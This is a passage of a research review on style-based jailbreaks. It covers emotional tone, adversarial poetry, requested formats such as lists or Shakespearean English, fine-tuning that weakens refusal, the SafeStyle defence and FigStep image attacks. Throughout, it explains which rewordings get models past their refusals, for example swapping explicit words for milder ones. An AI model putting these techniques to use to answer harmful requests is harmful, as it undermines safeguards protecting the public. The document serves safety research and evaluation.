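Both tones were also much more extreme than anything in Panda and Rai's study. The attack stretched words, repeated punctuation and mixed upper and lower case, and the irritable version accused the model of hiding the truth. The attack's success rose with the density of these features. Odd spelling alone could weaken refusal, and an accusation is partly an argument, so changing the "tone" changed several things at once. Unemotional text with the same spelling tricks would have been a useful control.

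Because the open models show their reasoning, Xun and colleagues could pick out the cases where Keye-VL-8B had recognised a danger in the picture. It still gave a harmful answer in 23.1% of those cases when asked the direct question, and in 95.9% when the request included the reason and the irritable tone. Poor comprehension therefore doesn't explain most of the failure. But Xun and colleagues never added emotion to the direct question, so the study can't show whether an emotional request works without a reason.

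## Requests written as verse

Verse changes a request's wording more than an emotional tone does, and the reported effect is larger. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Icaro Lab in Italy tested 25 language models from nine providers, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 62% of a small set of hand-written poems. In a much larger set of requests, they gave harmful answers to 8% of the prose versions and 43% of the verse versions.

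### The hand-written and converted poems

The hand-written set has 20 poems in English and Italian. Eight are about CBRN dangers, six about hacking, three about manipulating people, and three about AI systems escaping human control. Each sets a short scene in figurative language and ends with an instruction.

The larger set began as 1,200 harmful prose requests, 100 in each of twelve categories, from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, turned them into verse, using five of the hand-written poems as examples of style. Bisconti and colleagues sent both versions of each request to every model once, which produced about 60,000 responses.

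The converted set is much stronger evidence because each poem has a matching prose version. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *ASCII Attack* that such comparisons are generally lacking, and name the verse study as the closest exception. Each version also got only one try, so repeated attempts can't explain the difference. A typical model gave about 420 more harmful answers to the verse than to the prose, and the uncertainty would be only about 69 answers even if all 1,200 outcomes had differed between the two.

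Writing requests as verse raised the success rate by at least 24 percentage points in every category. The rate rose from 11.9% to 36.5% for sexual content and from 8.1% to 52.8% for privacy violations. Adding an echo to spoken requests, by contrast, had an effect in only a few categories.

The paper's most quoted claim is that verse can raise success rates up to 18 times. This matches the result for Qwen3-Max, whose rate rose from 2.9% to 55.4%. The average rate across all models rose about fivefold.

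The hand-written poems have no reported prose baseline, so nobody can tell how much of the 62% comes from verse. A table in the paper also lists them as the "top 20", so the team may have picked them from a larger collection. If it picked the ones that worked best, the average would be too high. Success also varied from 24% for one poem to 84% for others, so sampling error makes the average for poems of this kind uncertain by about 8 points in either direction.

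A later paper from the same lab, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, comes closest to providing the missing baseline. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on 20 pairs of poems and prose requests covering the same four subject areas. The model gave harmful answers to seven of the poems and six of the prose versions. The researchers don't say whether these are the original 20 poems. With so few pairs, the difference between verse and prose could be off by as many as seven requests, so verse may still have a substantial effect. But if prose versions of the original poems also often worked, the 62% figure would greatly overstate the effect of verse.

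### Differences between providers

The table below shows the average success rate for each provider's models. The averages for the hand-written poems were calculated for this report from the published results for each model.

| Provider | Models | Hand-written poems | Prose requests | Same requests in verse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 91.7% | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 3 | 88.3% | 8.9% | 65.8% |
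| Mistral AI | 3 | 86.7% | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Qwen | 2 | 80.0% | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 75.0% | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 2 | 70.0% | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 2 | 40.0% | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 30.0% | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI | 5 | 26.0% | 1.8% | 8.7% |

A model's results on prose requests did not predict its results on verse well. Qwen's models answered fewer prose requests than xAI's but many more of the poems. A developer that tested only prose requests would have had little warning of how its models would respond to verse.

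Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted the converted poems well, but the hand-written poems succeeded about six times as often on Anthropic's models and three times as often on OpenAI's. Human poets may write better attacks than DeepSeek-R1, which converted the other poems. The hand-written poems also cover different subjects, and the same requests might have worked in prose.

Calling the effect "universal" slightly overstates it. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers to verse than to prose (0.6% compared with 2.3%), a difference too large to be due to chance. GPT-5 nano gave more harmful answers to verse (1.5% compared with 0.8%), but the difference is only about eight requests and could be noise.

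### Model size

Bisconti and colleagues also report that smaller models refuse verse more often than larger ones from the same provider. Their clearest example is the GPT-5 family, where the hand-written poems succeeded 0, 1 and 2 times out of 20 on the nano, mini and full-size models. Those counts are far too small to establish a trend, but the converted set shows the same order, with success rates of 1.5%, 3.7% and 6.1%.

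Other model families don't follow this pattern. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 23.3% of the converted poems, compared with 8.9% for the larger gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3-32B also did worse than the larger Qwen3-Max, at 69.1% compared with 55.4%. The rates for the three Gemini models were within two percentage points of one another. Model size seems to have no general relationship to resistance to verse.

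Bisconti and colleagues suggest that where small models look safer, they may just be worse at understanding poetry. One of their two sample "safe" responses comments that the poem describes a process metaphorically and offers some generalities, but never refuses. The paper doesn't count such misreadings separately from refusals, so it's unclear how often they occurred.

### How reliable the judging was

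Three open models, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, judged every response by majority vote. All three were also tested, and DeepSeek-R1 had written the verse. Majority voting limits the effect of one judge being lenient towards its own answers, but it doesn't correct errors that all three share.

Five people checked 600 responses, giving 2,100 labels. Bisconti and colleagues report "strong agreement" with the judges but give no figure. They write in the introduction that the human check covered 5% of all outputs, but 600 out of about 60,000 is 1%.

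The criteria for harm were broad enough that a reply could count as a successful jailbreak if it engaged compliantly with a harmful request, even if it was useless. Bisconti and colleagues nevertheless call their rates a likely lower bound, saying they judged conservatively. That's hard to accept without error rates, particularly since they also acknowledge that language-model judges tend to overcount harm.

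False alarms are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If verse had no real effect, the judges would have had to wrongly flag about 38% of the harmless responses to poems while making few such errors on prose. This is possible, given how badly judges have done on other attacks, but Sorokoletova and colleagues found much the same gap in the follow-up study, where people verified the labels for all of Qwen3-14B's responses. The model gave harmful answers to 125 of 1,197 prose requests (10.4%) and 563 of 1,200 poems (46.9%).

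### Whether verse is only style

Bisconti and colleagues call verse a purely stylistic change. Metre and rhyme are style, but their poems also use metaphor, which can hide what a request is about. The harmless example they print describes a baker and asks how to make a layered cake, and a reader who didn't know its purpose would say it asks about a cake. If the harmful poems are equally indirect, many of them change the content of the request under the description test.

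After converting the requests to verse, the team discarded poems that no longer belonged to the right category of harm, which removed fewer than 1%. This check wouldn't have caught a poem that changed the request but stayed in the category. For example, "How do I take the front wheel off?" and "How do I look after a bicycle?" are both about bicycle maintenance, but they need different answers.

The conversion may even have been meant to hide the requests. Sorokoletova and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to convert requests from the same benchmark, and in their published instructions they told it to mask the original request as well as preserve its intent. The two papers probably used the same or closely related poems, though neither confirms this. According to the earlier paper, its instructions required faithful preservation and forbade any optimisation of the harmful content.

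A model can't give detailed help with a request it hasn't understood, so a genuinely harmful answer to a metaphorical request shows that the model understood it. Metaphor would then be closer to style than to concealment, at least for that model. But this reasoning applies only to specific, usable answers, and the judges' criteria also allowed vaguer ones. It also doesn't show whether metre and rhyme had any effect.

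An experiment with four versions of each request would separate the two. Here is how it would look for the bicycle question:

| | Plain words | Metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "How do I take the front wheel off?" | "How do I free the silver moon from its fork?" |
| Verse | The plain question in a rhymed couplet | The moon question in a rhymed couplet |

The published experiments mostly compare literal prose with metaphorical verse. Comparing literal prose with literal verse would show the effect of metre and rhyme alone, and comparing literal prose with metaphorical prose would show the effect of metaphor alone. If the effect of metaphorical verse were larger than the sum of those two, the combination would have an additional effect.

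All four versions should be about the same length and have the same content, as judged by the description test. In Sorokoletova and colleagues' data, the poems averaged 3.3 times the length of the prose requests, so length could explain some of the effect attributed to poetry.

### Evidence that vocabulary matters most

Sorokoletova and colleagues came closest to this experiment. Using 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, they removed one poetic device at a time from poems that had succeeded and added the same device to prose that Qwen3-14B had refused. The devices included alliteration, rhyme, metre, unusual word order and imagery.

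No poetic device was decisive. Adding or removing one changed the outcome about 16% of the time on average. Removing rhyme shifted 5 of 30 successful poems towards refusal, and adding rhyme made 7 of 30 refused prose requests succeed.

In those seven cases, the researchers had replaced explicit harmful words with milder synonyms to make the lines rhyme. They concluded that the milder words, much more than the rhyme, had changed the result. They then tested this directly by putting the explicit words back into the poems and taking them out of the prose. These changes consistently affected whether the model answered, while swapping more neutral words did not.

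Purely figurative language seems to have mattered less than one might expect. In a worked example, adding or removing a figurative passage made no difference to the safety of the model's response. Another version of the same poem still worked as a jailbreak without most of its metrical devices, and the model refused only when almost nothing poetic remained.

Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that successful poems combine many small irregularities of style with the avoidance of explicit harmful words. The evidence is better for the avoidance of harmful words. Any rewording could change some outcomes, and they report no baseline of ordinary prose paraphrases, so the 16% may not reflect poetry. They also give no counts for the vocabulary test, which is the most important result in the paper. All the results come from 30 pairs and one small model.

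If vocabulary is the main cause, a prose request that avoids the same words should work nearly as well as a poem, and a poem that keeps them should mostly fail. Testing both on the 25 models of the original study would take fairly little work, since the prose requests and their poems already exist.

### What happens inside the model

According to DW's news report on the original study, *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), it was "not entirely clear why" the poems worked. Bisconti and colleagues suspect mismatched generalisation, since safety training presumably contains few poems, but they didn't test this.

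In the follow-up, Sorokoletova and colleagues looked for a cause in Qwen3-14B's attention, the weights that a language model gives to earlier words as it writes each new one. They recorded these weights over the first 50 tokens of each response. They grouped the weights by stage of the response, layer of the network, and type of word in the request, such as figurative, technical or openly harmful, which gave 72 numbers per request. They then trained simple classifiers to predict two things from these numbers.

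The classifiers distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Within verse or prose alone, they predicted whether the response would be harmful with only about 66% accuracy, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. The researchers infer that the model recognises poetry reliably but that its refusal depends on something else.

In the first result, the classifiers may have detected little more than the layout of a poem, because attention to punctuation, which in this study included line breaks, was among the strongest signals. The weak second result could mean that refusal happens elsewhere in the network, as the researchers suggest, or that 72 averages discard the details that matter. Both results are correlations. A more direct test, which the researchers propose for future work, would be to change the model's internal response to verse and then measure refusal.

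### The Portuguese essay and other criticism

*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, December 2025) is a critical essay with no experiment. Queiroz argues that Portuguese needs its own tests because its grammar and verse traditions differ from those of English and Italian. He proposes comparing specific metres, from seven-syllable to twelve-syllable lines, which would also help to isolate the effect of metre.

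His main complaint is that the Icaro study doesn't separate the effects of metre, rhyme and figures of speech, which Bisconti and colleagues list among its limitations. He also objects that one language model wrote the poems and others judged the answers, and that outsiders can't check the work because the poems are secret. Keeping working attacks private is reasonable, but vetted researchers could still audit them.

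Queiroz is less reliable on the results. He complains that the paper gives no figures by model or risk category, though it has tables of both. He also writes that models readily refused the hand-written requests in prose, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

He suggests that experimental prose, in the manner of Gertrude Stein or James Joyce, might work even better than verse because it is harder to recognise as unusual. This is only a conjecture, but testing such prose would be a useful control, because if it worked as well as poems, verse itself would not be the important factor.

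### Newer models and images

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison between prose and verse, and no published test seems to cover the leading models released in 2026. Icaro Lab's later studies suggest that unusual literary forms remained a problem, but those studies changed more than the style of the requests.

In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), the lab embedded harmful requests in 40 short stories and asked models for a literary analysis. The attack succeeded 71.3% of the time across the original 25 models and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and 82% of the time on Gemini alone. The study also has no baseline of plainly worded requests, and its prompts combine the unusual style with a fictional setting and an apparently legitimate task.

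*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) provides the better evidence. It tests 31 models from eleven providers on AILuminate requests and on five kinds of literary or scholarly rewrite, such as theological debates and stream-of-consciousness memoirs. The original requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewrites about 55%. Success on the rewrites averaged 16.7% for Anthropic's models and about 42% for OpenAI's, well above their rates for converted verse, although the models tested may differ. But none of the five kinds is ordinary verse, and each deliberately hides the request and requires the model to interpret it. The results show that models could still fail on disguised requests in early 2026, which is a broader problem than sensitivity to poetic form.

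Nobody in this line of work has tested verse with images. Many of the models in the original study can take images, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4, so the results apply to multimodal models, but only when the prompt is text alone. A picture could make a poem more effective by supplying an innocent setting, or less effective by making the metaphor obvious. Researchers could find out which by sending each prose request and its poem both with and without the same picture.

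## Requested format, and how training creates the weakness

A plainly worded request can ask for its answer in a particular form, such as a list, a poem or a news story. The phrase that specifies the form, such as "create a list of", is called a style pattern. The request itself stays in prose, unlike in the verse experiments, where the harmful request was written as a poem.

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, studied style patterns in language models given only text. They first compared prompts, as most work on style does. They then trained a model on harmless data in a single style and measured how its refusals changed, which gives much better evidence of where the weakness comes from.

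A requested format is only partly style. Most people would describe "Create a list of tools for taking off a front wheel" and "Which tools do I need to take off a front wheel?" the same way, but if someone asked for the tools in a sonnet, any careful description of the request would mention the sonnet.

### Requests with and without the pattern

Xiao and colleagues collected harmful requests from seven public test sets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and the medical set MedSafetyBench. GPT-4o cut each request down to its core intent, using only words from the original, and the researchers treated the removed words as the style pattern. To take a harmless example, "Create a list of bicycle tools" would become "bicycle tools". After dropping the 4% of requests that GPT-4o left unchanged, the researchers had 2,134 pairs. They sent both versions of each request to 36 models, and GPT-4o judged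 the answers.

Of the 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often when the pattern was present. A paired t-test gave p = 0.0002, so a difference this consistent would be very unlikely if patterns had no effect. That p-value probably overstates the certainty, since the models aren't independent. Nine are versions of Qwen, and the three DeepSeek models are built on Llama and Qwen. Still, the increase appeared in all seven test sets, and in two it affected 34 of the 36 models. Two other judges, both built to detect unsafe text, gave much the same results.

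Mistral's models had the largest increases, while the Gemma and Llama models had small increases or decreases. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted the effect.

Xiao and colleagues call the increase "ASR inflation" and argue that published attack success rates (ASRs) overstate how often models answer a harmful intent stated on its own. That may be true, but the higher figure is arguably more realistic because users send requests that contain more than the bare intent.

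### What else disappeared with the pattern

A bare noun phrase isn't a request, so a model given only "bicycle tools" might reasonably write a general paragraph or ask what the user wants to know. If it did the same with a harmful topic, the judge would score the answer 0 even though the model hadn't refused. In the paper's main example, Mistral-Nemo did refuse the bare topic, but the study reports success rates, not refusals, so it's unclear how typical that was.

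In the published examples, GPT-4o sometimes removed content too. One request asked for a protocol for testing lithium on people with undiagnosed bipolar disorder without their consent. The shortened version, "Test efficacy of Lithium on patients without informed consent", omits the disorder and turns a request for a document into an order to run a trial, which a language model can't do. Other changes could have made compliance easier, such as turning a question about how to write a deceptive email into an instruction to write one.

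The researchers checked 100 pairs by hand and also used an entailment model, which tests whether one text follows from another. But a phrase that has lost some detail still follows from the original, so this test can easily miss what GPT-4o left out.

*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) found that even slight changes to prompts shift success rates by statistically significant amounts. Arbitrary edits wouldn't shift results in the same direction for 32 of 36 models, but systematically deleting the words that make a sentence a request could. A good control would have replaced each pattern with neutral words such as "Tell me about", so that both versions were complete requests.

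The best reply to the objection is a smaller experiment in the paper's appendix. Xiao and colleagues chose 50 harmful intents, added six patterns to each, and tested all 36 models again. This table shows how much each pattern raised the average success rate above that of the intent alone:

| Requested form | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| List | 1.5 |
| Code | 3.5 |
| Legal document | 5.1 |
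| Poem | 10.2 |
| News story | 13.4 |
| Shakespearean English | 28.7 |

The paper summarises this by saying that each pattern raised the rate in roughly half the models or more. The legal pattern falls short of that, since it raised the rate in only 16 of the 36 models. Shakespearean English raised it in 31.

The list pattern, the paper's main example, had hardly any effect. It added 1.5 points, or about 27 harmful answers out of 1,800. That increase would exceed the uncertainty only if at most 182 answers had changed. The true uncertainty is larger than this calculation assumes because every model received the same 50 intents.

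The baseline in this experiment is still a bare intent, so comparing the patterns with it doesn't fully answer the objection. Comparing the patterns with one another does, because "Create a list to ..." and "Respond in the style of Shakespearean English to ..." are both complete requests with the same intent. The 27-point gap between them is the strongest evidence in this half of the study that the requested form matters.

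Part of that gap could come from the judge, since changing the requested format also changes the kind of answer it assesses. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) placed fixed sentences before or after unchanged answers and checked whether eight automatic judges changed their verdicts. Most judges changed very few. Commentary that made no new claim flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts, but a token refusal placed before a harmful answer flipped 19.9%. Instructing the same judge to ignore tone and framing reduced the second figure to 1.7%. Errors like those caused by the commentary are far too few to explain a 27-point gap, although Zhou and colleagues didn't test answers written entirely in old-fashioned English.

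The answers may also differ in how much harm they could do. A poem about a dangerous procedure will often leave out the quantities and steps that a list would include, but both count equally toward the success rate.

### Attention and familiar phrases

Xiao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention weights, as Sorokoletova and colleagues did for verse. For each request, they took the average attention to the words of the style pattern and subtracted the average attention to the words of the harmful intent. They ranked the 35 models whose attention they could measure, once by this difference and once by the increase in success rate.

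The two rankings had a correlation of 0.456, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. This association is moderate and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006) if the models are treated as independent. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models that focus more on the pattern are easier to jailbreak with it.

This correlation is weak evidence of causation. Mistral's models were high on both measures and Gemma's were low on both, so the correlation may largely reflect differences between a few model families that differ in many other ways. Style patterns also usually come at the start of a request, and a word's position affects how much attention it gets. The correlation disappeared on MedSafetyBench, one of the two test sets where patterns affected nearly every model. The researchers explain that attention differed very little between models on that set, but then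 something else must have caused the increase there.

They also searched the public instruction-tuning data of the OLMo models. Instruction tuning is the stage of training in which a model learns from example requests and answers. The researchers counted how often each pair of neighbouring words in a style pattern occurred in this data. Patterns that had made a request succeed were more common there than patterns that had not.

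This fits a hypothesis called superficial style alignment. If nearly all the requests for lists in a model's training data are harmless, the model may learn to treat a request for a list as a sign of harmlessness. Another possible explanation is that common patterns tend to accompany milder requests. For example, "Write a" often introduces a request for a joke or an article, and a model might answer a harmful request for an article more readily than one for technical instructions. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the training data, but not by searching it alone.

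### Training a model on one style

Researchers already knew that further training on harmless data can weaken refusal. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed this for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat with two ordinary instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. The effect depends heavily on the choice of examples. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) reported that training on a selected set of harmless examples raised GPT-3.5's attack success rate from under 20% to over 70%. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the most damaging of these examples tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) found that models became significantly less safe on inputs formatted like the new training data, but stayed safe when the format differed in certain ways.

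Xiao and colleagues tested whether the same was true of style patterns. They took 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, reduced each to its core, and wrote several versions of it. One instruction was to explain the role of analytics in marketing, and its other versions asked for the explanation as a list or a poem, with the pattern at the start or the end. GPT-4o answered every version.

They then trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each on one style. All, half or none of the training data had the style, and the rest was unstyled versions of the same instructions, so the topics stayed the same while the amount of style changed. They tested each copy on the 2,134 harmful requests, rewritten in every style, and averaged the results of three runs.

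All the training made the model less safe. Training on lists reduced safety the most overall, even on requests in other styles, and training on varied styles reduced it the least. The attack success rate rose especially sharply when harmful requests matched the style of the training data. Mixing in unstyled data removed most of this increase, while the position of the pattern made little difference. The sharp rise for matching styles also appeared with news stories and legal documents.

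In a later experiment with 10,000 training examples, training on news stories raised the success rate of harmful requests for news stories by 34.2 points, but raised it by only 0.8 points for the same requests in their original wording. Training on legal documents raised the rate by 56.7 points for requests for legal documents and by 52.3 points for the original wording, so most of that increase had little to do with whether the requested format matched the training data.

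This design gives stronger causal evidence than the comparison of 36 models because the researchers chose the training data. Every copy started as the same model, was trained on the same topics and was tested on the same harmful requests. The objection about bare noun phrases also doesn't apply here, because an odd or ambiguous phrase is equally so for every copy.

Testing every trained copy on every style also separates the effect of matching from two others. If A(t, s) is the success rate of a model trained on style t and tested on style s, the effect of matching for lists and poems is

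M = [A(list, list) − A(list, poem)] − [A(poem, list) − A(poem, poem)]

Suppose training on lists adds 10 points to every success rate, and every model answers harmful requests for poems 20 points more often than those for lists. Each effect cancels out, so M is 0. A positive M means models are especially weak in the style they were trained on.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the model had only memorised an opening phrase. After list training, harmful requests that asked for a list in different words still succeeded much more often than before. The success rate rose far less for requests that shared only the opening word with the training data and didn't ask for a list. So the model had learned something about requests for lists beyond the exact wording.

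It is less clear what the model learned, because the training changed the answers as well as the requests. A model trained on 1,000 list requests answered with lists may have learned to treat such requests as harmless. Or it may have acquired a strong habit of starting a list whenever someone asks for one, instead of opening with a refusal such as "I'm sorry". Training on the same styled requests with plain answers would help distinguish these explanations.

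The experiment also doesn't establish that ordinary training caused the increases in the 36 released models, because few developers would train a model on a single style with no examples of refusal. Some independent evidence suggests that training on form alone can change how readily a model answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that training aimed at response style made a model answer ambiguous questions more often, although it measured social bias, not jailbreaks. Researchers are still studying why harmless training weakens refusal, most recently in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026).

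### Fifty refusals in the same style

If the weakness arises because a style appears only in harmless requests during training, adding harmful requests in that style, paired with refusals, should remove the weakness. Xiao and colleagues call this defence SafeStyle. They took 50 examples from an existing set of harmful instructions and refusals, rewrote the instructions to match the style of the new training data, and mixed the resulting examples into 10,000 harmless ones.

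The table shows the change in Llama-3.1-8B's success rate, in percentage points, when the harmful test requests matched the training style. "Ordinary examples" are safety examples in their original mix of styles. "Protected openings" is an earlier defence that limits how much training can change the first words of an answer.

| Training style | No defence | Ordinary examples | Protected openings | SafeStyle |
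|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | +0.5 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | +0.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −1.0 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −6.5 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | +0.2 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | +0.2 | −8.4 |

The benefit of matching is clearest for poems. Without a defence, training on poems produced about 840 extra harmful answers to the 2,134 requests. Ordinary safety examples reduced the increase to about 350, and matched ones led to slightly fewer harmful answers than before the training. For lists, ordinary examples worked about as well as matched ones on this model.

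The large fall for Shakespearean English implies that the original Llama answered at least 34% of those requests. So besides preventing new damage, SafeStyle taught the model to refuse in a style where its original safety training had evidently worked badly, as mismatched generalisation would predict.

According to the paper, SafeStyle is the only method that fully preserved safety after training on poems. That is true only on a very strict reading, because protecting the openings of answers kept the increase to between 0.1 and 0.6 points on all three models tested. If protecting the first few words prevents most of the damage, a large part of the problem is probably that the model learns to open with a list or a poem. The one clear exception was a rise of 26.7 points on Gemma 3 after training on Shakespearean English.

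SafeStyle's main advantage over protected openings is that it leaves the model more useful. Xiao and colleagues measured usefulness by having GPT-4o compare each model's answers to harmless requests against reference answers, with a correction for length. Training on poems raised Llama's win rate by 16.8 points with no defence, 16.6 with SafeStyle and 12.2 with protected openings. Averaged over the six styles, the gain was 9.4 points with no defence and 8.9 with SafeStyle. Larger amounts of safety data made the model safer but less useful.

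These comparisons used ordinary harmless requests, so they would show whether a model had started to refuse everything, but not whether it had become too cautious about innocent questions on subjects such as poisons or burglary.

SafeStyle mattered less on real training data, where the styles were already mixed. Training Llama on Dolly without a defence raised the attack success rate by 41.6 points. The rate fell by 3.7 points with ordinary safety examples and by 4.5 with SafeStyle. SafeStyle beat ordinary examples on both datasets and all three models, but usually by only about a point. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-3B and Llama on Alpaca, where it led by 5.8 and 4.1 points. In a reasoning model built on Llama, training without a defence raised the rate by only 6.3 points for news and 1.3 for legal documents, so there was little damage for a defence to repair.

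Xiao and colleagues also report that SafeStyle protects models against styles not seen in training. For models trained on legal documents, the average success rate over all six styles fell by 1.5 points with SafeStyle and by 0.9 points with ordinary examples. For models trained on news stories, it fell by 1.6 and 1.0 points.

These averages include the trained style, where SafeStyle has its largest advantage. If the models are the same ones as in the table above, simple arithmetic gives the change for the other five styles alone:

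| Training style | SafeStyle, other five styles | Ordinary examples, other five styles |
|---|---|---|
| Legal document | −0.1 | −3.0 |
| News story | −0.3 | −2.1 |

SafeStyle seems to have prevented damage on styles that are really unseen, but ordinary safety examples did slightly better. The same calculation implies that undefended news training lowered attack success by about 5 points on the other styles, which conflicts with the finding that harmless training raised it everywhere. The two sets of results may not be fully comparable, so it would be better to report each unseen style separately.

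### The missing experiment with images

No published study appears to have trained a multimodal model on harmless pictures in one style and then tested its refusals in several styles. The usual explanation for visual jailbreaks assumes the result such an experiment would look for. For example, *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (2025) argues that safety training covers a narrower range of unusual images than general training does, but it presents this as a "conceptual approximation" rather than a measured result. *SPQR* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning can undo the safety training of image generators, but those models make pictures instead of answering questions about them.

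The closest experiments on multimodal models support different conclusions. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of LLaVA-1.5 with extra safety training. The harmful and harmless questions in its training data tended to open with different words, and the model had learned to rely on this. Changing the opening raised the jailbreak success rate from nearly zero to 29% with one try, while other paraphrases had little effect. Safety training can therefore make refusal depend on a superficial feature of a multimodal request, though here the feature was in the typed text.

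Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, found that the pictures in safety examples hardly mattered. They trained four LLaVA models to refuse harmful questions, first with the original pictures and then with unrelated harmless ones. Either way, the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from over 96% to below 0.4%. The swap caused a problem only for a model built on Llama 3, which complied with 38.4% of FigStep's requests instead of none. If refusal carries over from unrelated photographs to pictures with harmful words drawn on them, it might carry over to charcoal drawings too.

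But Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 safety examples with 5,000 ordinary ones, a far higher proportion than SafeStyle's 50 in 10,000. So many refusals may make a model cautious about everything, and these models did refuse more harmless questions afterwards. The typed questions in the safety examples were also still harmful, so the models could learn to refuse from the text alone. Finally, the researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if it was harmless or irrelevant.

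An image version of Xiao and colleagues' experiment could start with 1,000 harmless photographs, each with a question and an answer. An image editor would turn each photograph into a charcoal drawing and a cartoon, and people would describe the images and remove any pair whose descriptions differed. The researchers would then train one copy of a multimodal model on each style and test every copy on harmful requests in all three styles. The same formula for M applies, with photographs and drawings in place of lists and poems.

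Using images would improve on the original design. Asking for a poem changes the answer, but the answer to "How do I take this wheel off?" is the same whether the bicycle is shown in a photograph or a drawing. All the copies could train on identical answers, so any effect of matching would have to come from the style of the input and not from a habit of opening answers in a certain way.

The test would need harmful pictures with neutral typed questions, because many models refuse a harmful typed question whatever the picture shows. It should also control for trivial features of the images. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Uncontrolled Variable* that attaching a blank white image to borderline but harmless questions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate from 12% to 63% and GPT-4o mini's from 12% to 46%. In some models the effect varied with the colour and size of the blank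 image. Every version of a picture should therefore have the same dimensions, and the test should include a greyscale photograph alongside the charcoal drawing to show whether removing colour alone changes the refusal rate.

The last step would be to train two copies of the model on the charcoal data plus 50 refusals, illustrated with photographs for one copy and charcoal drawings for the other. If Wang and colleagues' result holds with so few examples, both copies should refuse harmful drawings equally well. If Xiao and colleagues' result for poems carries over to images, the copy trained with photographs should recover only part of its safety.

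## Style compared with content and framing

Much of the effect of FigStep, the best-known content-based jailbreak of multimodal models, comes from the form of the request. The attack puts the words of a harmful request in an image and uses a neutral typed prompt to ask the model to complete what the image shows. Gong and colleagues tested it with 500 harmful questions on six older open models. It succeeded on an average of 82.5% of the questions, compared with 44.8% when the same questions were typed.

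FigStep made the most difference on topics that a model usually refused. On the version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama-2-Chat, it raised the success rate from 5.1% to 76.9% on seven such topics. On the other three, the model already answered 67.3% of the typed questions, and FigStep raised this to 96.0%.

### The image and the list

Besides moving the words, FigStep turns the question into the heading of a list for the model to complete. Gong and colleagues tested these two changes separately and together on three of the models, using 50 questions. The average success rates were:

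| Form of the request | Typed | In an image |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 20% | 10% |
| List to complete | 30% | 88% |

Moving a question into an image lowered success by 10 points, and turning a typed question into a list raised it by 10. Making both changes raised success by 68 points, whereas adding the two separate effects would predict no change.

The list in FigStep is a style pattern, like the requested formats that Xiao and colleagues studied. FigStep therefore combines a content-based change with a style-based one, and each has little effect without the other.

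These averages count a success if any of five tries worked, and they don't distinguish refusals from other failures. CogVLM often answered typed questions by saying that the image contained no information, which makes typed requests look safer than they were. With CogVLM excluded, the typed list still succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 91% for the list in an image.

Gong and colleagues also tested a version of FigStep whose lettering barely stands out from its background, which changes only the visual style. This lowered the success rate on the three open models from 82–92% to 52–68%, but raised it from 48% to 56% on GPT-4o and from 34% to 52% on GPT-4V, an earlier commercial model. The faint lettering may have made the request harder for the open models to read while helping it get past text-reading filters on the commercial ones. However, the test used 50 questions, so the gains on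 the commercial models amount to only four and nine more successes.

### FigStep on newer models

*Adversarial Style Optimization* includes FigStep, without added styles, among its comparison attacks:

| Requests | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 37.3% | 40.8% | 40.6% | 39.5% |
| VLBreakBench | 10.8% | 31.0% | 18.1% | 32.4% |

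These rates are far below 82.5%, but the newer models aren't necessarily that much safer. The requests and the judge were different, and the paper doesn't state how many tries FigStep had. It also has no results for the same requests typed as text, so it can't show how much the image contributed.

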